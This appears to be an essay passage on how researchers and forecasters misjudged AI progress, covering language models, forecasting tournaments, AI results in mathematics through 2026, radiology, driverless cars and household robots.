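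Light further training, or fine-tuning, may also give early signs of an ability. If a small model fails a task when prompted but succeeds after training on a few examples, a larger one may soon manage without the examples. The history of instruction tuning gives this idea some support. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes a study in which training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at a much larger size. Soon afterwards, another team got the benefit in smaller models with a different design. So the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and a developer who tries several kinds of training on small models may see it sooner. But success in a small model after fine-tuning doesn't show how much larger a model must be to succeed without it.

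The most precise forecasts so far concern very simple abilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied how small language models learn to continue a repeated pattern. If a text has already contained "Loebner Prize" and "Loebner" comes up again, a model with this ability predicts "Prize". The network first has to develop a component that links each word to the one before it. Howe used the time when this component appeared to forecast when the ability would arrive.

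Across 30 training runs with identical settings, the order in which the runs formed the component almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The component formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. A forecast based only on the models' settings would have predicted the same point in training for all 30 runs.

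Howe then tried to make the rule fail by designing an artificial language in which the early component was useful for a different reason. In ten runs where the models could not acquire the full ability, the component formed anyway, and the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which required a combination of parts of the mechanism, gave none. Howe recorded the predictions before collecting the data, so hindsight cannot explain the success.

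A rank correlation shows that the forecasts were in the right order, but not how many steps each one missed by. A larger limitation is that the method only works if someone knows which component comes first. Researchers understand the mechanism for repeating a pattern, but nobody has a comparable account of how a network learns to seem like a person. Howe does not claim that the method is ready for the largest models.

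These methods also give different amounts of notice. A warning that comes with 15% of a training run left might arrive days or weeks ahead, which could help a developer decide whether to stop. A prediction from models trained with a tenth of the computing power would give about 20 months' notice if computing power kept doubling every six months, but much less if a company spent ten times as much on its next model.

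Even a perfect forecast of the model would not have been enough to predict Turing test results, because they depended so much on the persona the model was given. A forecaster would also have had to guess how good people would become at telling a model whom to imitate.

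## Why chatbot builders and language researchers misjudged it

Published perplexity scores fell steadily in the years before ChatGPT, but most of the people who knew chatbots best still expected little from language models. The builders who entered contests mostly wrote rules by hand, while language researchers largely ignored the contests and had been training statistical models for years. One explanation may therefore not fit both groups.

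### Knowing one method well

Someone who has written chatbot rules for 15 years knows how much work the next improvement takes, and may estimate how far away the goal is by how much more of that work it would require. Steve Worswick thought in 2020 that chatbots had progressed little since ELIZA, and Dmitry Brant had concluded much the same from contest transcripts. This was fairly accurate for rule-based chatbots.

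The same habit can make people too optimistic. In 1955 the founders of AI research proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, and they expected a significant advance on at least one. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) suggest in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the founders were confident because they had often turned complicated problems into simple models that worked, and language looked like another such problem.

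People may be too hopeful about a method while it is new and has been tried only on easy problems, and too gloomy about the goal once the method is old and each improvement takes a lot of work. If so, professionals in other fields should forecast well while their tools stay the same and badly when somebody introduces new ones. This doesn't explain the language researchers, many of whom already used neural networks by 2018. It doesn't quite fit Worswick either, who fully expected Google to be able to build a better chatbot than his.

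### A theory of what language requires

Many researchers thought conversation required something that a text predictor lacked, such as grammatical rules, a body or knowledge of the physical world. Anyone sure of such a theory has little reason to follow text predictors' scores, because they expect progress to stall. Even Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who had long favoured general learning methods, said in a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Richard Sutton*, that neural networks' success at language had been a surprise because "language seemed different".

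Some researchers also read forecasts into theories that contained none. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) examines how later papers cited Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Bowman accepts their conclusion under their definition of meaning, but other researchers cited it as a finding about how models performed. One team cited it as proof that models could not learn meaning from text alone, then proposed an improved way of training on text alone, which could not have helped if the argument applied.

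Research on forecasting gives some reason to distrust a strong theory. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over about two decades and found that experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues count theoretical rigidity against a forecaster.

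But the field had no single theory, and respondents to the 2022 survey were evenly split over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. The most confident mistakes should come from fields whose members largely agree on what their work requires. Their theories can still be useful if they can be used to predict a specific task that the next model will fail, because anyone can check that prediction. LeCun's example of the object on the table was valuable for this reason, although his prediction was wrong.

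### Contests and scores

The Loebner Prize rewarded evasive answers and paid too little to fund research, which helps explain why hobbyists and the public saw no progress. These flaws can't explain the views of researchers who ignored the prize. More money alone would not have fixed the problem, since the Alexa Prize offered $1 million and its results were hardly more informative.

Ordinary research funding may have had a similar effect. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers about the history of their field. Older participants remembered when DARPA, the American military's research agency, provided "patient money" that didn't require results. One said that a director appointed in 2001 wanted to see scores every year. Some participants thought this had held back ideas that didn't do well immediately, including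 neural networks, until about 2011. Others said shared scores had brought people together and exposed elegant methods that didn't work.

Both accounts are plausible. A yearly score works well for comparing methods that already work, but it is a poor guide to how far a weak method could improve. Other fields that fund research by annual results will therefore probably be slow to notice a method that starts badly.

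Conversation also lacked a good graded measure until SSA, and researchers distrusted perplexity because of a study that had not tested it. But scores elsewhere in NLP were clearly rising. One participant in Gururaja and colleagues' study recalled about twenty years of gradual progress at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, whereas models "solved" most newer tests within a few years or even months. Poor measures explain why few people saw chatbots improving, but not why researchers who had seen such rapid progress on so many other tests didn't expect the same in conversation. People in a profession with good graded scores should be surprised less often, but only if they believe the scores.

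### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, blamed researchers for working as if the available computing power would never change. He thought the history of AI had repeated the same sequence several times:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. The program improves, and they find the work satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the added knowledge may even get in the way.
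4. A more general method overtakes the program by using far more computing power for search or learning.

In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess complained that this was not how people played. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat Go champions. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

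The mistake is easy to make because research projects are short. If computing power doubles every two years, it quadruples during a four-year doctorate, and a student may gain more from a clever idea than from the extra computing power. But the computing power used for language models was doubling about every six months, which means 256-fold growth in four years, so the idea may be obsolete before the student graduates.

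While others ignored computing power, many early forecasters of human-level AI relied on little else. Language researchers had better evidence that it mattered, because their field had already been through a similar episode.

### The first large language models

In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024), Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues date the first era of large language models to 2005. These were n-gram models, like the simple predictors trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and they counted short sequences of words. Google used them to help its translation system choose fluent sentences.

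In a talk that year, Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers a bar chart of accuracy against the amount of training text. Each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about the same amount, up to a system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. One of Saphra's co-authors was there and remembers the audience realising within about a minute that years of their research no longer mattered.

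Researchers with less data often improved their systems by adding grammatical structure. Google tried the promising methods at full scale, but its statistical system remained essentially a table of phrases and their translations until the company replaced it. This history closely matches Sutton's sequence.

But translation researchers could also have drawn the opposite conclusion. Each step in accuracy required another doubling of the data, so the returns on spending diminished. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware and efficient software clearly won the annual contest for translation into English. Then neural networks swept the contests within about two years, and Google switched to them in 2016. Saphra and colleagues take this as evidence that progress is not continuous. A researcher who remembered this history might have expected transformers to stop improving too, until someone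 invented a replacement.

A few of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought the later scaling was different in kind. One said that earlier efforts had shown only "diminishing returns", whereas new abilities now appeared as well. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that scaling transformers also brought diminishing returns in loss. Researchers could not tell from the earlier efforts how much more useful each reduction in loss would make a model.

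### What the lesson leaves out

By 2007 Google had an n-gram model trained on two trillion tokens, about fifty times as much text as Meena was later trained on, but it could not hold a conversation. More data and computing power help only if the method can use them. Sutton names search and learning as methods that can, but does not say how to tell in advance which kind of learning will work, or when.

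The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that machine learning still depended on human ingenuity, which now went into designing the networks and preparing the training examples. An image-recognition network, for instance, works well partly because its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He also objected that training was becoming too expensive for universities and that some chip designers expected computing power per chip to double only every twenty years.

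Brooks was right about human effort. ChatGPT is a good example, since contractors wrote model answers and ranked others. The slowing improvement in chips was a weaker objection, because companies bought more chips, and the computing power used in training grew much faster than chips improved. This is also a problem for Sutton's version, which credits the falling cost of computation, because much of the growth for language models came from bigger budgets. A forecast therefore had to include a guess about how much companies would be willing to spend.

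Sutton is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson. He told Patel that they use enormous computing power but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

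Given these limits on the lesson, we should expect professionals to underestimate machines most where a general method already works a little, training data are plentiful and spending is rising quickly. Their doubts deserve more weight where data are scarce or slow to collect.

### Old failures and old hype

Researchers also underestimated new models because they relied on studies of older ones. In 2017 two researchers showed that slightly altered passages could fool programs that answered reading-comprehension questions. The best program they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder version of their test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but according to Bowman, researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

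Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the behaviour of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, from 2018. The models were typically nearly three years old. On one common-sense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, got 96% right. A reader of the latest papers could therefore have thought a problem was unsolved when a newer model had nearly solved it.

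Ten papers are a small sample, and a similar check later that year found a lag of two years. Careful analysis takes time, and some weaknesses persist in newer models. But the mechanism can operate even when everyone is careful and unbiased. It should affect any profession that learns about AI from journals, whenever models improve faster than reviewers can assess papers about them.

Past hype made matters worse. In 2018 one team announced that its translation system had matched human translators, a claim that several later studies found exaggerated. Researchers had good reason to resist such announcements, but Bowman thinks many overcorrected. Some relied on test questions chosen because a particular model had got them wrong. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, so a low score on such a test does not show how capable the model is.

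Bowman also suggests that researchers may be tempted to stress a system's limits to discourage harmful uses. He warns that this can backfire, because a company that sees the system working will stop listening to them. His examples show that misleadingly negative statements were common enough to find easily, but not that a reaction to hype caused them, since authors might have misread their sources. If hype was the cause, the largest overcorrections should appear in professions that have recently paid for a failed AI product.

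### Distance from the people doing the scaling

Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the groups that built the largest models had never worked closely with academic NLP, and that academics saw them as outsiders. For a while, many academics also frowned on publishing studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. One of these academics, Anna Rogers, called testing it "product testing for free". This was a fair complaint about how science should work, but it discouraged researchers from examining the model from which they could have learned the most about the future.

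Status also mattered. Most of the researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues thought little of applying a known method to one more task, and those who saw scaling this way called it obvious or easy. A minority disagreed and said their colleagues underestimated the engineering involved. The low opinion may have hurt forecasting, because work that is easy to repeat with more money is also easy to extrapolate, but researchers in a field that rewards originality have little reason to ask how far a known method will go.

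These interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, so ChatGPT may have influenced participants' answers. Most participants were academics, and nearly all worked at Western institutions. Academic researchers were paying attention to transformers, and in 2021, 47% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. They were studying a model they could download and run, which probably explains part of the lag that Bowman found.

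Distance from the companies building the models can't be the whole explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues had made their scaling laws public. But distance probably affected how seriously people took those laws. Professionals outside the companies will probably be furthest behind when the companies keep their best models private and hire few people from the profession.

### Asking experts or building models

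Even without these problems, nobody should have expected very good forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues use the psychologist James Shanteau's list of ten conditions under which experts tend to judge well. For example, the task should be repetitive, and experts should be able to divide it into parts and find out how they did. Armstrong and colleagues thought that predicting a date for AI clearly met only one condition, that people expect some errors. The first convincing chatbot arrives only once, so researchers can't practice forecasting it the way doctors practice diagnosing a common illness.

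Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking experts to help build an explicit model and then using the model, instead of asking them for a verdict. One of their examples is Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book made many predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements from it, and 42% of their verdicts were true or weakly true. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than his judgement. This is weak support for models in general, because nobody measured how difficult the predictions were or how well other forecasters would have done.

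In early 2020, a forecaster could have estimated a chatbot's perplexity from computing power, and then its Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) from perplexity. That forecast would have been uncertain, but a critic could have said which step was doubtful, which wasn't possible when a forecast rested on a general feeling that conversation was hard.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning more work and resources, from those that need "insight", such as proving the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics. Grind is much easier to forecast. Most language researchers seem to have thought conversation needed insight, but the scaling laws were evidence that a large part of it needed only grind.

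### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was obvious and to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Steady progress from Meena to ChatGPT is easy to see now, but in 2020 the trend could have stopped, as plenty of earlier AI trends had.

The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote at the time, such as Shieber's 1994 article and the January 2020 papers on Meena and scaling laws. This evidence did not make ChatGPT certain, but it justified assigning a substantial chance to rapid improvement. The 2022 panel had far more evidence and still predicted that milestones only months away would take several years. We can fairly criticize that error without hindsight, but it would be unfair to blame anyone for not predicting that ChatGPT would arrive in November 2022.

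Leading supporters of scaling did not foresee ChatGPT's effect either. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following but not such mainstream popularity. Google had invented the transformer and had announced its chatbot Meena almost three years before ChatGPT, yet Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* describes Google's parent company reorganising its AI laboratories in response to ChatGPT. Bowman, who had warned colleagues against underestimating language models, wrote in 2021 of upheavals in education, medicine and law "over many years or decades", but students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but none of these people had a comparable way to predict how many people would want to use a chatbot.

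### The cases people remember

Another objection is that people tell the story of chatbots because the sceptics lost. A reader of Armstrong's forum post about the 2014 paper similarly complained that the paper discussed Dreyfus only because he had been partly right. The reply was that the 1955 proposal was also famous and had been very wrong. That shows the selection did not favour one side, but both cases are famous because the outcome was surprising, and forecasts that came true unsurprisingly are missing.

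The objection is right that one dramatic failure can't tell us how often professional sceptics are wrong. It does less damage to the explanations, some of which have separate evidence, such as the lag that Bowman measured. But most of the same habits also produced good forecasts. In the 1960s Dreyfus judged the prospects for conversation by the limits of existing methods and by a theory of what people do when they understand each other. He was also reacting to hype. His judgment of chatbots built from handwritten rules held up for half a century.

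## Forecasts of other abilities, 2016 to 2026

Forecasting tournaments avoid part of this selection problem because their organisers write the questions before anyone knows which answers will be surprising. Several tournaments have covered AI since 2021, and most of those included mathematics. Mathematics is therefore a good subject for checking whether other specialists made the same mistake as the language researchers.

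### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. MATH is a collection of problems from high-school mathematics contests. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which smaller language models had scored about as well as guessing. The other two tested whether a program could name the action in a short video and recognise photographs altered slightly to mislead it.

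| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Videos | — | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered photographs | — | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Even that had seemed too fast to Steinhardt, who thought most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. When his group released MATH, somebody told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any machine.

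The forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the first forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Hypermind's site also limited how wide a range people could enter, but this can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, for a separate forecast without that limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

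A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that everyone should have been less certain. When the forecasters made their predictions, the published results came from only two models, and neither had written out its working before answering, a technique that came later. A score of 7% under those conditions is weak evidence of what better elicitation might produce. The same reader recalled another language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

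Some forecasters did much better in the next round. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within the ranges Steinhardt had published a year earlier. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated what each might add. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) found that most of these improvements had happened, though he had forgotten that developers would also train on more data. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, even though he estimated that just combining two already published methods would have given 74.2%.

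Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts about equal to the Metaculus crowd's and ahead of everyone else's. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a ranking, especially when the person doing the ranking is one of the forecasters. But his method resembles the explicit model that Armstrong and colleagues recommended, and it let him see which part of his reasoning had failed. One participant in the contests did not answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

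### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, held a larger competition in 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, the others "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts, argued, and could then change their minds. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

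| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the specialists' figures would imply a 0.2% chance of all four occurring. They weren't independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of language models would raise every score at once. The specialists may therefore have made one large mistake rather than four.

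The specialists did better than the generalists on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Steinhardt found one likely reason for the gap. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They seem to have missed that Minerva had just reached 50%. People who follow a field hear such news sooner, even if their judgement is no better.

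Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and both expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. A simple rule that extended the current trend was more accurate than the individual forecasters and at least as accurate as their combined median.

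They also misjudged spending on training runs, the main cause of progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. The specialists had started with a much higher figure and lowered it after talking to the superforecasters, so the discussion made this forecast less accurate.

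### What people expected of mathematics

The Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school students, who have nine hours over two days to write complete proofs for six problems. In 2024 a specialised Google system, AlphaProof, solved four of them with the help of a geometry program. Its solution to the hardest was a long case-by-case proof that would be tedious to read. General-purpose language models did worse.

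*What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI just before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, gave a system like AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. It gave language models a 60% chance of solving three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal, and a 5% chance of solving one of the two hardest problems or showing real creativity. Days later, language models won gold by solving the first five problems, including one of the two hardest.

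Epoch AI had also warned that a medal is an unreliable measure. The score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and a machine might reach it by working laboriously through problems that happened to suit it. In August 2025, it was still reasonable to doubt that contest results were strong evidence of research ability.

At that time, the Forecasting Research Institute put a much harder question to its new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI researchers, economists and other specialists every month. The institute asked how likely AI was to solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help solve one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for solving each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one.

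In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 specialists gave a median chance of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. But the specialists seriously disagreed about 2030. A quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

One doubter, a mathematician, observed that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Other doubters said that Millennium problems required new concepts, and that language models could only recombine old ones or would need an entirely different design. One panellist quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away" from AI contributing anything serious on the problems.

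The optimists replied that mathematics has a clear structure and that a computer can check a proof. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The doubters mostly ignored his claim or dismissed it as corporate publicity.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says that Hassabis's statement influenced him more than anything else. He also tried to correct for the bias of assuming that a problem is hard for a machine because mathematicians have failed to solve it, since computers are often good at things people find very hard and bad at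 things people find easy (Moravec's paradox).

The median forecast from the seventeen people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. This question was stricter, since the AI had to work alone and a journal had to publish the proof.

### The record from May to November 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain algebraic transformations can be reversed if they pass a simple test. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check and that brute force was highly unlikely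 to have found it.

That month, several AI systems also got perfect scores at the Olympiad. Ajeya Cotra reviewed her January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given an 80% chance to this kind of success on the hardest problem, but only a 20% chance to AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. By August she thought the second had happened in spirit, though some readers objected that the systems still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Several people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts predicted too much progress.

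In September AI solved a Millennium problem for the first time. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026) reports that OpenAI had some 10,000 AI agents explore different approaches in parallel. The agents proved that a smooth flow can blow up, and the proof checker Lean verified the result.

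In OpenAI's proof an outside force acts on the fluid, which *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes as a controversial loophole. The official statement of the problem seems to allow such a force, but many people wanted to know what a fluid does without one. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

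The same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid. Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis in 2014 as their example of a goal that needs insight and so defies forecasting.

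Hassabis was roughly right about the date, although a competitor reached the milestone first. The doubters who thought language models would need a new design were wrong, much like the researchers who had thought conversation required grammar or a body.

The panel's low forecast for 2027 will probably count as correct, because the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published for at least two years. Mayland had put the chance by 2027 at just 2% for this reason. A proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before the autumn of 2028, so anyone relying only on the official answer for 2027 would conclude that AI had not yet solved a Millennium problem.

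### Did graded scores show it coming?

AI was improving quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. In a survey of 421 people at the end of 2024, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in the coming year was 40%. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* These forecasters were optimistic about AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

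Nobody knew what score on FrontierMath would correspond to solving a problem that had been open for a century. Forecasters in 2020 had faced the same difficulty with perplexity. In autumn 2025 AI systems were still solving fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and panellists cited this as a reason for doubt.

More specific signs appeared during 2026. In January, Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) described specially trained AI systems that had found new candidates for blow-up in simpler versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported that mathematicians had named Navier–Stokes as the next Millennium problem to be solved, although experts had previously told Howlett it was centuries beyond them. Some still doubted how much AI would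 contribute. Someone who followed fluid mathematics closely therefore had several months' warning, compared with almost none from the panel's median forecast the previous summer.

The ability to check proofs may explain why steady improvement produced such sudden success. In a conversation, one bad reply can spoil the whole. In mathematics, failed attempts cost only time and money if a reliable checker can pick out the one that works. Suppose a system has a chance p of solving a problem on each of k independent attempts. Then

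chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance p of solving a problem is one in a thousand per attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success rises to 63% with 1,000 independent attempts and 99.995% with 10,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, and no number of attempts helps if p is zero. But a modest rise in p, combined with a large budget, can turn a hopeless problem into a solved one within a year. A benchmark that records one attempt per problem would barely show the change.

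### A physicist's test

Andrew Strominger, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, had been unimpressed by ChatGPT. Early in 2026, his former student Alex Lupsasca, who had joined OpenAI, invited him to try a more powerful internal version. The Harvard Gazette article *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* describes what followed.

Strominger chose a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei together, that he and two colleagues had failed to solve. Physicists had sometimes assumed that a certain kind of gluon interaction could not occur. Strominger's group thought it could, but their only formula for it was very complicated, and they couldn't find a simple one. Neither he nor Lupsasca expected a breakthrough. Lupsasca thought the model would probably get stuck, which would at least show OpenAI what to improve.

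The public model, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, proposed a simple formula, and the internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculation by hand. Strominger said they might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

His expectation was reasonable, because the group had given an earlier version of ChatGPT the same problem the previous spring and "it just fumbled". Like Christopher Potts, the linguist who tested GPT-3 in 2020, he learned more from a task he expected the model to fail than he would have from an easy one. However, the test covered only one problem, which the group chose partly because they could state it clearly, and much of physics consists of deciding what to ask. An OpenAI employee also helped to run the test.

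### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. In 2026 hospitals still employ radiologists, and medical graduates still enter the field.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That narrower claim was closer to the truth, since programs now read some kinds of scan very well. But a hospital with an excellent program for finding lung tumours still needs radiologists to decide which scans a patient should have, compare them with the medical history, discuss them with other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

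Reliability in unusual conditions matters too. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that reads medical images well but fails when there is dirt on a slide. A benchmark of clean images would not reveal this weakness, which could seriously harm a patient.

Hinton's main mistake was about what a radiologist's job consists of, and the radiologists who doubted him had the relevant knowledge because they did that job. Language researchers knew their field just as well, but they misjudged what a machine could do.

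### Driverless cars

The same speaker recalls that in 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said we would have driverless cars in five years. Google already had prototypes that drove well in ordinary traffic. These showed only that a car could handle most situations, but they made it natural to think that most of the work was done.

Proving that a driverless car is safe takes far longer. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. If a fleet of driverless cars covers N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident only that its true death rate is below 3 per N miles. The fleet would therefore need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. Less serious accidents are more common, so counting them gives an answer sooner. But a driverless car cannot make 10,000 attempts at a junction and keep the best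 one, so it has to be reliable on every attempt.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was among those who doubted the early dates forecast for self-driving cars. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he describes himself as pessimistic about when they would arrive and refers to his earlier posts on unusual situations they would have to handle. He was right to be pessimistic, but the optimists were professionals too, so people could not have settled the question by deferring to experts.

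In 2026 passengers in several American cities can hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel, but driverless cars are still far from replacing human drivers. At the end of 2024 they provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The LEAP specialists expected 7.3% by 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed that it would double instead:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

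He thought specialists paid too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. The share of trips is a useful graded measure in this case, and tracking it could have corrected both Brin's optimism and the view that driverless cars would never come.

### Household robots

Progress in robotics has also been slower than many specialists expected. The 2016 AI Impacts panel, which was too cautious about language, was too optimistic about folding laundry. In 2026, robots that do general housework are still unusual in homes, although vacuum cleaners and other machines do single, narrow jobs.

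Clearing a table is a good example of Moravec's paradox. The task seems easy because almost any adult can do it, but every table is different and a robot has to judge weight, grip and balance. The internet contains a lot of text about clearing tables but very little record of what a hand feels while doing it. A robot that drops one glass in a hundred would also be too unreliable for most kitchens, so an impressive demonstration is poor evidence of a useful product.

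AI has improved faster at planning tasks done on a computer than at housework, but more slowly than at mathematics. In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party, and a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding with 100 guests. In August she was unsure whether AI could organise the party yet, and it clearly could not organise the wedding.

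### How often professional doubt was wrong

The table counts each broad ability once, with the doubters who were best placed to know.

| Ability | Who doubted it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like conversation | Many language researchers, up to 2022 | Wrong |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Specialists in the 2022 tournament | Wrong |
| Solving a Millennium problem by 2030 | Most LEAP specialists | Wrong |
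| The gluon problem | Strominger and Lupsasca | Wrong |
| Replacing radiologists within ten years | Many radiologists | Right |
| Widespread driverless cars by 2017 | Brooks and other roboticists | Right |
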